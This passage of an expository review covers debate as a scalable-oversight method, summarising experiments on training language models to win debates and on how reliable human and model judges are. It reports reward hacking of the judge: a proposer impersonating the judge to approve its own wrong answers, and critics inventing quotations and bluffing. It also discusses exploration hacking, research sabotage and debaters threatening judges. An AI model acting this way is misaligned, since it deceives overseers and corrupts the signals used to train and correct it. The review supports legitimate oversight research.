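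One possible explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which debater argued for it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role, but they didn't measure those beliefs. If the judge shared the debaters' moral views, which is plausible for models trained in similar ways, a debater defending its own position would win more often even with a weaker argument. The questions also have no correct answers, so a debater being more persuasive when it argues for what it believes doesn't show that the truth has an advantage.

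Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the debaters took turns. In five of the six model pairings, whoever spoke second won far more often than chance would allow. Kovařík and Carey had suggested treating such an effect as a warning sign, because in their theoretical model, a debate is probably not tracking the truth if swapping the order of speakers changes the result a lot.

In these sequential debates, Carro and colleagues let one debater choose its side, which is closer to the free choice in the 2018 proposal. Before choosing, the debater read a description of the judge, written to conflict with the debater's own position. For example, if its position was that duty should come before revenge, the description might be of someone who favoured vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched when they had no description.

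Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides less often when they expected an opponent than when they expected to argue alone, as one would hope, but the two OpenAI models switched more often. Nobody had trained the models to win debates, so their choices aren't evidence of an equilibrium. The experiment also didn't test whether those choices would help them win, because the actual judge was told to be objective and had no such personality. Carro and colleagues leave open how a debater's choice of side affects its chance of winning.

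## What self-play training converges to

The models in Carro and colleagues' experiment chose their sides without having been trained to win debates. In the 2018 proposal, debaters train against each other until neither can improve. Irving and colleagues expected this to provide a natural curriculum, because a beginner only has to beat another beginner, and each improvement by one debater makes the other's task harder.

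Irving and colleagues also described how self-play could go wrong. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once nobody lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how, so a debater that goes back to lying wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions, as the first version of the Go program AlphaGo did, can prevent such cycles. Later versions of AlphaGo managed without a pool, and Irving and colleagues warned that using one does not guarantee that cycles won't occur.

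Guan and Hou's attempt to train prover-estimator debate ended in exploitation or empty arguments. Four other experiments trained language models to win ordinary debates, but none used exactly the 2018 game. In two, the experimenters assigned the answers, and in the other two, one model chose its answer and its opponent could only criticise it.

### Early training with assigned sides

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 on the QuALITY stories, which the judge couldn't read. The debater wrote one argument for each of two answers without seeing the opposing argument. Its reward for each argument depended on how strongly the judge preferred that answer to the other. Meanwhile, the judge trained on the correct answers.

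After 50 training steps, the debater beat its earlier versions, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The gain probably came from training the judge, because stronger debaters didn't make any version of the judge much more accurate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debater, so any change in accuracy came from the debater. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had already trained on human verdicts, and the debater was the much smaller Llama 3 8B. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech and played the debate to the end from each. Training then made the debater more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

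The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Judge accuracy showed no such trend when a consultant was trained the same way. The debater learned to quote the story about twice as much as before, while the consultant seemed to quote it less and repeated itself more. When GPT-4o was the judge instead, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge had (correlation 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. This suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

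Refutation seemed to make little difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's speeches. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. The 2018 argument depends on one debater exposing the other's lies, so these results support debate but not the reason Irving and colleagues gave for it. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, neither experiment could show whether training leads a debater to choose the true answer.

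### A critic that learned to condemn everything

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares its own experiment with one by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the debater chose its answer. A proposer wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem and a critic attacked it. Qwen3-30B played both roles, and the judge was usually a much weaker Llama model that didn't change during training. In the longer version, the proposer replied to the critic, and the critic spoke last.

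They chose these roles partly because, when each debater proposed an answer, the two often offered essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about trivial details. That is roughly the outcome hoped for in the 2018 paper, but it leaves the judge with nothing useful to decide.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training the proposer with no critic and worse than training it on the true answers. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods' results were hard to tell apart because that judge made almost no mistakes at the start.

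The critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emphatic language. In the longer debates, it first said the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

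The proposer could still improve because training compares several attempts at the same problem, and correct solutions earn more as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even more often than correct ones.

The results are preliminary, with one random seed for each set-up. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3 could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why the experiment limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to fit what it already knew into fewer tokens.

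### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the fullest test so far in August 2026. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that still had room to improve on these problems. The judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below this and soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake the older one supervising it.

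One round of the main game works like this:

1. Alice, the proposer, reads the problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique. The limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and exceeding it costs him reward.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
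4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and both roles contribute to its training. In the baseline, Alice trains with the same judge but without Bob. In a separate run, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, to estimate the best result the other methods could achieve. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

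### What happened without a critic

In the baseline, Alice's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while her reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues call this *reward hacking*. Training strengthens whatever the judge rewards, both correct mathematics and anything that exploits the judge's mistakes. Once Alice has learned the easier mathematics, exploiting those mistakes may raise her reward faster.

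Alice learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed, and to add commentary in which she posed as Bob or the judge and approved her own work. This commentary appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's visible reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated her steps instead of checking them.

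One late solution answered a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and at lunch the secretary says that letter 8 is already typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice answered 128, because any combination of letters 1 to 7 might remain and there are 2⁷ combinations. But Alice had assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next. It could also have been typed before lunch, or it could arrive after some of the remaining letters had been typed. If k earlier letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. Alice's solution included several imagined verdicts in her favour, and the judge accepted it.

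Kenton and colleagues tracked hacking by measuring how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. A judge can have high accuracy and still miss most wrong answers. Suppose that 75 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge approves all of them and 24 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is accurate 76% of the time, but the coefficient is only 0.17 because the judge rejects just one wrong answer. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily during training.

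Learning to persuade a judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems. The model trained on true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, while the gap was much smaller for the model trained with the judge. They suggest that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool might then be enough to teach Alice a habit that she uses everywhere.

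### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The peak was also slightly higher:

| Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
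| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but they say this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, even though the problem's difficulty affects all of them.

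The steadiness matters more than the 2-point gain. A developer can find the baseline's peak only by checking Alice's answers against the true ones, and a developer who had the true answers wouldn't need the judge. Without them, the developer would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model, because the reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore learned more slowly, which may by itself explain part of the delay in hacking. A slower baseline run would help to settle this. But slower learning doesn't obviously explain why debate reached a higher peak, or why Alice's worst behaviors from the baseline didn't appear.

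Two other attempts to simplify the judge's task failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, Alice learned to hack faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, but in the best-of-N experiments, improving the critic had hardly helped the proposer. Both results could be right, because a proposer that picks the best of 20 solutions has little chance to adapt to the critic, while over a whole training run Alice can learn what a frozen critic always misses.

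### Why the critic was not honest

Bob learned mainly to point out steps that Alice had skipped or hadn't justified, which often persuaded the judge, and to quibble over wording, for instance by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training, he often admitted that Alice's solution was right, but by the end he rarely did.

He was usually told to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. In some runs he was instead told to present the strongest case against Alice. He behaved the same way under both sets of instructions because the reward was the same.

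Suppose Alice solves 75 of 100 problems, and when Bob is honest, the judge gives all eight votes to the right side. An honest Bob earns 25 points in total, 1 for each wrong solution and nothing for the correct ones. If he attacks every solution and wins one vote in eight on the correct ones, he earns about 34. He does better by being dishonest, although he almost never wins a majority of the votes on a correct solution.

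In this example, Alice still has an incentive to give correct solutions, because a correct one earns her 0.875 and a wrong one earns her nothing. Her answers can therefore improve while Bob's criticisms get less honest.

In the 2018 game, Bob could give the same answer as Alice and have an even chance of winning. As a critic he can't, and he is rewarded only when the judge decides against her, so he has a reason to attack even correct answers. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this because they didn't want to train any debater to deceive. But the critic's role may protect against the forgetting they feared. Even an honest Alice makes mistakes, and Bob's reward depends on finding them, so he keeps practising how to find flaws.

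The scoring rule also encourages quibbling. Irving and colleagues had suggested graded scores so that a losing debater wouldn't gamble on a misleading argument that was unlikely to work. Averaging eight votes gives a graded score, but it also rewards Bob for an objection that sways a single vote. If the reward depended only on the majority verdict, most of his quibbles would earn nothing, though the training signal would be coarser.

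Some of Bob's arguments were honest. In one debate, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. She looked for the lowest value at which a certain cubic equation could have three positive solutions, but used a condition that didn't guarantee them. Bob correctly pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that the equation has only one real solution at her value, and the judge rejected her answer.

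Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob could do better with a different reward. They froze Alice and trained him using the true answers. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

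### Limits on the players

Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because he had learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favour longer arguments. This time the *judge hacking* came from the critic, and it left Alice with almost no reward for being right.

Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. But a limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge also stops him from explaining some subtle errors, which need more words. At 150 words he already used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held up.

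Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of training with debate unless developers restrict the players. Wells and colleagues' critic supports this view. The judge was weak, and the critic had the last word in the longer debates. Both teams concluded that a critic that can overpower the judge will learn to do so.

This also affects how to read the 2018 hope about equilibria, because the word limit is a rule of the game and changing the rules changes the equilibria. Kenton and colleagues adjusted the game until training gave good answers, without knowing beforehand that its equilibrium was honest. They could tell which answers were good because they had the true ones. On a question such as which research plan is best, nobody would have the true answer to tune the rules with.

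### A weaker judge and one more turn

To make the judge depend more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues switched off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It could then rarely solve the problems on its own. They compared Alice alone, Alice and Bob, and a longer debate in which Alice also wrote a rebuttal.

The weak judge's verdicts degraded least in the longer debate, which added a rebuttal, and most when Alice was alone. Alice was also most accurate in the longer debate and least accurate alone. With the rebuttal, she was nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and only one critique. The weak judge started out less reliable than the normal judge, but its verdicts degraded at about the same rate. The extra turn hadn't helped with the normal judge, perhaps because there was little degradation left to prevent.

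The debates became uglier, and with the weak judge Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals. His valid points were nearly all about copying mistakes. Alice also used capitals and made accusations in her rebuttal. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read the rebuttal, and Alice's original solutions were better. Kenton and colleagues regard this as tentative evidence for adding turns, though they admit that the players didn't behave as they had hoped.

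### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also began some runs by telling Alice to find the right answer privately, then present a convincing solution that led to a wrong one. At first Alice did so, often clumsily, and in one case wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it.

The model's accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs, but training brought it to about the same peak. The model eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems, which Kenton and colleagues suggest was the easier way to win. The same thing happened in the baseline, so the effect isn't specific to debate. As before, the critic kept accuracy from falling after the peak.

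Bob was harder to correct. With the weak judge, Kenton and colleagues also told him to always argue for the wrong verdict, and at the end of training he was still inventing errors, many of which the judge accepted. Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates with this judge, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and Alice started trying correct answers early enough for training to reward them. A model with a lasting goal of misleading people might behave differently, especially if it avoided answers that training would reward.

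### Whether training had settled

Bob's win rate against Alice stays the same if both improve at the same speed, so it can't show whether they have stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved versions of the model throughout one run with a 100-word limit. They played each version's Alice against Bob from the same point in the run, from 5% of the run earlier, and from 5% later.

Later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles. Alice's accuracy on new problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

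This is reasonable evidence that the two players had settled. If they had been cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, later versions would have kept beating slightly earlier ones. A cycle that took half the run would be harder to detect, though, because versions only 5% apart might play almost the same way.

This doesn't prove that the players had reached an equilibrium, which would also have to hold against strategies that neither player ever tried. The comparisons only included opponents from nearby points in the same run, and these had all learned from similar debates. Training can also stall because the judge's votes are too noisy to show which of two good arguments is better, or because what the model learns as Bob interferes with what it learns as Alice, since they share the same weights. Accuracy levelled off 2.6 points below the run with true answers, and Kenton and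 colleagues don't know why.

A better test, which Timbers and colleagues used, would be to freeze Alice and train a new Bob only to beat her. If the new Bob soon learned to win far more often than the old one, the original pair had been far from equilibrium, however stable they looked.

Even a true equilibrium could include dishonesty by Bob, because quibbling may be his best reply to a correct solution under these rules. The hope in 2018 was that both debaters would try to tell the truth in every equilibrium, but training in this game could at most achieve that for Alice.

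### What else convergence requires

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch covers an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make the full argument yet.

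Their argument requires training to reach an approximate *global* equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. They divide this into three claims:

- Models with realistic computing power can play the equilibrium strategies. For prover-estimator debate, this means that the estimator needs only polynomially more computation than the prover, and a proof would have to establish it.
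- Training has reached a *local* equilibrium, where small changes to either model no longer help it. The evidence would be that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable.
- This local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

Kenton and colleagues' comparisons between saved versions are evidence for the second claim but little evidence for the third, which Buhl and colleagues find the hardest to support. The theoretical result Buhl and colleagues cite is that equilibria in Stackelberg games, where one player commits to a strategy first, can be found in polynomial time if all the strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies don't. They also suspect that training could take very long, because turning knowledge gained from many examples into an explicit argument might require an enormous tree of claims.

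Training could also get stuck at a poor solution, and Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that it won't. In principle, a model could also steer its own training by exploiting the training process. They set this possibility aside by assuming that the system is only slightly better than people.

Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Suppose Bob knows a kind of counterargument that would expose Alice's lies but never uses it because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Training can't reward it, so the reward levels off and the players appear to have converged, even though a better strategy exists. Buhl and colleagues call it "mostly a hunch" that this is the main way for training to miss the equilibrium.

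A developer would therefore need *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up high rewards. Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further against a frozen Alice, as in the test described above. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. This works less well if Bob is holding back too, which is possible when the two share weights. Buhl and colleagues also suggest drawing many samples from a model the developer trusts and using the best to estimate how much reward the trained model should have found. They expect that developers will also need new methods that look inside the models, and they describe the lack of reliable guarantees as a major gap.

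An equilibrium here describes a model's behaviour over all questions, since the same weights determine how it plays every debate. An approximate equilibrium therefore allows some errors, and a model could lie on a small share of questions without losing much average reward. Buhl and colleagues accept this and restrict the argument to settings where a few bad answers can't do serious harm. They also want debate training to continue while the system is in use, because a model that played well in training may behave differently on new kinds of questions.

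Buhl and colleagues point out that more exploration needn't improve results if the reward is bad, and Kenton and colleagues' critic, Bob, is an example. When Bob could write as much as he liked, his exploration led him to a strategy that won almost every debate by exploiting the judge. The word limit improved the results by making that strategy unavailable. With this judge, removing every obstacle to exploration could therefore move the players away from the truth even as it brought them closer to an equilibrium.

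## How reliable the judge must be, and how reliable judges were

In these training runs, critics won by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The proof of Theorem 1 needs a judge that makes no mistakes, because a single wrong verdict can change the result of a debate between perfect players.

### One wrong verdict out of eight

The earlier formula, ∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z), is true. Alice wins by setting x to true and then giving z the value Bob chose for y.

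Suppose the judge is right about seven of the eight ways the game can go, but when all three letters are true, it mistakenly decides that a bracket is false.

| Alice sets x | Bob sets y | Winner with a perfect judge | Winner with the judge that errs once |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | Alice | Bob |
| true | false | Alice | Alice |
| false | true | Alice | Alice |
| false | false | Bob | Bob |

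Bob now has a winning reply to each of Alice's openings, so perfect play gives the wrong answer. If both players chose at random, only one game in eight would reach the faulty verdict, but when Alice sets x to true, Bob sets y to true because that leads to it. If she avoids the error by setting x to false, Bob sets y to false and the judge correctly declares him the winner. Anyone who checked that transcript would find no mistake by the judge, although the debate gave the wrong answer.

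The judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because Alice's winning strategy can lead to only two of the eight endings. A judge that was wrong about the other six would still produce the right answer.

Longer statements give debaters more chances to find one that the judge wrongly accepts. If a judge would wrongly accept one closing statement in 1,000, and Alice has 5,000 to choose from, there is a 99.3% chance that the judge would accept at least one of them, assuming the errors are scattered at random. A perfect Alice would find it, however badly the debate had gone for her.

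Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater might also bribe or threaten the judge, which would work even if the debater couldn't follow through, as long as the judge believed it could. They leave open how gradually debate fails as the judge gets further from the ideal.

### The threshold argument of 2018

Irving and colleagues replied to this kind of worry by arguing that there must be some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' capacity limits debate. Whether people are above it is an empirical question. The theorem supports only part of this argument, because it shows that a judge who never errs is good enough, but not how much worse a judge could be and still be good enough.

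Irving and colleagues worried most about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The researchers expected perfect debaters to try to influence this bias. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

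They suggested five remedies: take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to people who judge well, change the instructions or the setting, find out which questions people can't judge, and train the judges. There was already some evidence for weighting judges by ability and for changing the instructions or setting. Tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who is prone to belief bias, and some studies, though not all, had found that time pressure affects it.

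Majority voting works only if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of nine is right 98% of the time. But perfect debaters would look for falsehoods that fool most people, and if a falsehood fools 60% of people, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

Judges also have to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice names the lemma where she thinks the first mistake occurs, and the debate narrows to one small inference. A judge who has never heard of forgetful functors or left adjoints can still see that if forgetful functors are unique and left adjoints are unique, then the left adjoint of a forgetful functor is unique.

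Model judges can fail at steps like this. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error itself. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information.

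### Learning what the judge accepts

Theorem 1 also assumes that the debaters know the judge perfectly, whereas models in training have to learn from its verdicts what it will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how many wrong answers the debaters give while they learn. In each round, one debater, the Proposer, answers a new yes-or-no question, the other, the Responder, argues against the answer, and the judge announces which answer the exchange supports.

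The debaters never see the true answer. They know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but they don't know which one it is. For each possible judge, the true answer to a question is the one that a Proposer could defend against every reply. The debaters make a mistake whenever the Proposer's answer is false.

Lechner and colleagues first consider debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. The *debate learning dimension*, d, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on them even though the judge never errs. The adversary chooses the questions and the verdicts, as long as at least one possible judge fits every verdict so far. It then picks as the real judge the remaining one that makes the most of the debaters' answers wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that d is the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without choosing at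 random.

In ordinary online learning, the learner also answers one question at a time, but sees the correct answer after each guess. The counterpart of d is the Littlestone dimension, L. If k of these answers are actually wrong, a good learner makes at most k + √(kL) + L mistakes, ignoring constants. In the long run, its error rate approaches the share of wrong answers it was shown.

In debate, k wrong verdicts can force on the order of dk mistakes, where d is the dimension. If 100 of 10,000 verdicts are wrong and d is 10, the ordinary learner makes about 142 mistakes (1.4%), while the debaters could make on the order of 1,000 (10%). Lechner and colleagues also found a randomised strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average, so the true limit can't grow faster than dk.

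The paper illustrates the difference with a simpler example, in which every question has the same answer but the debaters don't know whether it is yes or no. Each question allows four possible exchanges of arguments, one of which leads the judge to the wrong verdict, and the debaters can't tell which. Three verdicts in four are right, so the debaters soon work out the answer and make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, the chance that a verdict is right falls to 3/4 × 2/3, or one half, so the verdicts carry no information about the answer. After 300 rounds, the judge has made about 100 of these random errors and the debaters have made about 150 mistakes.

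These results hold for sets of judges that Lechner and colleagues constructed to make learning hard. Nobody has estimated d for human judges, so the theory can't predict how much harm a given human error rate would do.

Lechner and colleagues also found that opposition can slow learning. In one example, the Proposer has a single question and a choice of two arguments. One leads the judge to the truth whatever the Responder says. After the other, the judge accepts whichever answer the Responder supports. A Responder that minimizes its worst-case losses has no reason to object, because in the worst case it loses every round anyway. If it agrees with a Proposer who has chosen the wrong answer and the weaker argument, the judge approves, and the Proposer repeats the mistake forever. This happens a quarter of the time. If the Responder instead counts only losses it could have avoided, it always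 objects, and the debaters make at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

In another example, debaters who oppose each other with this improved goal can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. On most questions in the example, the Proposer has to guess which argument the judge will accept, so it can't guarantee losing fewer than half its rounds. Guessing forever on the one remaining question doesn't worsen that guarantee, so the goal gives the Proposer no reason to learn the answer. But a Proposer that did learn it would also meet the goal. This suggests that the goal is too weak, so the example is weaker evidence against opposition than it sounds.

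The cooperating debaters both want to give true answers. Developers don't know how to train models to want this, so the 2018 proposal makes the debaters opponents.

### Guarantees from two error rates

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, avoid the problem of a single fatal error by having a person make many small checks. Their protocol is closer to consultancy than to debate, since one language model defends a claim while the person asks for details and checks them. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

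The guarantees depend on how often, in each round, a check would pass a false claim even if the person did it correctly, and how often the person does it wrongly. Given upper limits on both rates, Zhang and colleagues put an upper limit on the probability of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model says. For a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly.

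The table applies this to a check that exposes a false claim at least half the time, on the assumption that the model always answers adequately. The sum of the two error rates is how often a false claim could survive a round.

| Person's error rate per check | Checks needed to keep false acceptance below 1% | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 93% |
| 5% | 8 | 66% |
| 10% | 10 | 35% |

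More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Zhang and colleagues also model the effort each check takes. They find conditions under which several small checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while one large check with the same total effort doesn't. This depends on the small checks being easy enough, which isn't certain. They cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

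To use the guarantee, someone has to establish that both limits hold after every possible conversation, including one that the model has steered. For some tasks, the limit on the first rate can be established. If a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one requirement at random will find a violation at least 2% of the time, whatever the model says. The human error rate has to be measured, and Zhang and colleagues have no estimate of it because a second language model played the checker in their simulations.

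### Human judges and human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) measured how accurately people judge debates between skilled human debaters. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to take turns debating and judging. As in Khan and colleagues' later experiment, the questions came from the difficult part of QuALITY, only the debaters could read the story, and the experimenters assigned the sides.

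In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge then wrote comments, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The scoring rewarded accurate probabilities and subtracted a small penalty for each extra round. Judges learned the correct answer after each debate, so they could improve with practice. Michael and colleagues also ran consultancies, and repeated both set-ups with GPT-4 doing the arguing.

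| Who argued | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely significant (p = 0.04). The test treats the sessions as independent, although some shared a story or a question. Michael and colleagues also added consultancy partway through the study. They thought the highest possible accuracy was about 92.5%, since some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

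Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at fooling judges, who were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). This is probably why having an opponent didn't help judges when GPT-4 argued.

Judges of human debates made about 24 errors, which Michael and colleagues sorted by cause, sometimes giving an error several causes. In 46% of cases, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Many of the others were the judge's fault:

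- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.
- In 29%, the dishonest debater played to a mistaken intuition of the judge's.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.
- In 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning.

Michael and colleagues think that requiring an extra round would fix the last two problems. The second of these looks more like belief bias, which a better liar could exploit more. Inattention was also a problem in debates between models, where Khan and colleagues found that it contributed to 25% of people's wrong verdicts.

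Accuracy also varied between judges. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This gives some support to the 2018 suggestion of choosing better judges, but even 36 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of about 8%. Confidence was only a partial guide to accuracy, since judges of human debates were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

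Michael and colleagues warn that the dishonest debaters may not have found the best strategies, or may have given up too early. If so, the judges' 84% accuracy depends partly on how well those students could lie.

### People and models judging a stronger model

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate corrects what judges already believe. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate of three turns per side, and chose again. Carro and colleagues recruited human judges so that about half started with a mistaken general view of the topic.

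The study's 507 human participants were spread over five conditions. The reported percentages are consistent with 92 people in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change wasn't significant.

This is evidence that debate moved people towards the right answer, but the effect is less certain than the 16-point rise suggests. The two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily differ by chance (p ≈ 0.25, on a simple comparison of 92 and 80 people), and a score of 57.6% from 92 people isn't reliably better than guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its rise may be the drift back towards 50% that happens when people guess twice.

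In another condition, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly above chance. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028). Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't help further. People who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the whole pooled sample.

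Carro and colleagues also ran the debates with language models as judges. The table shows results for six models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
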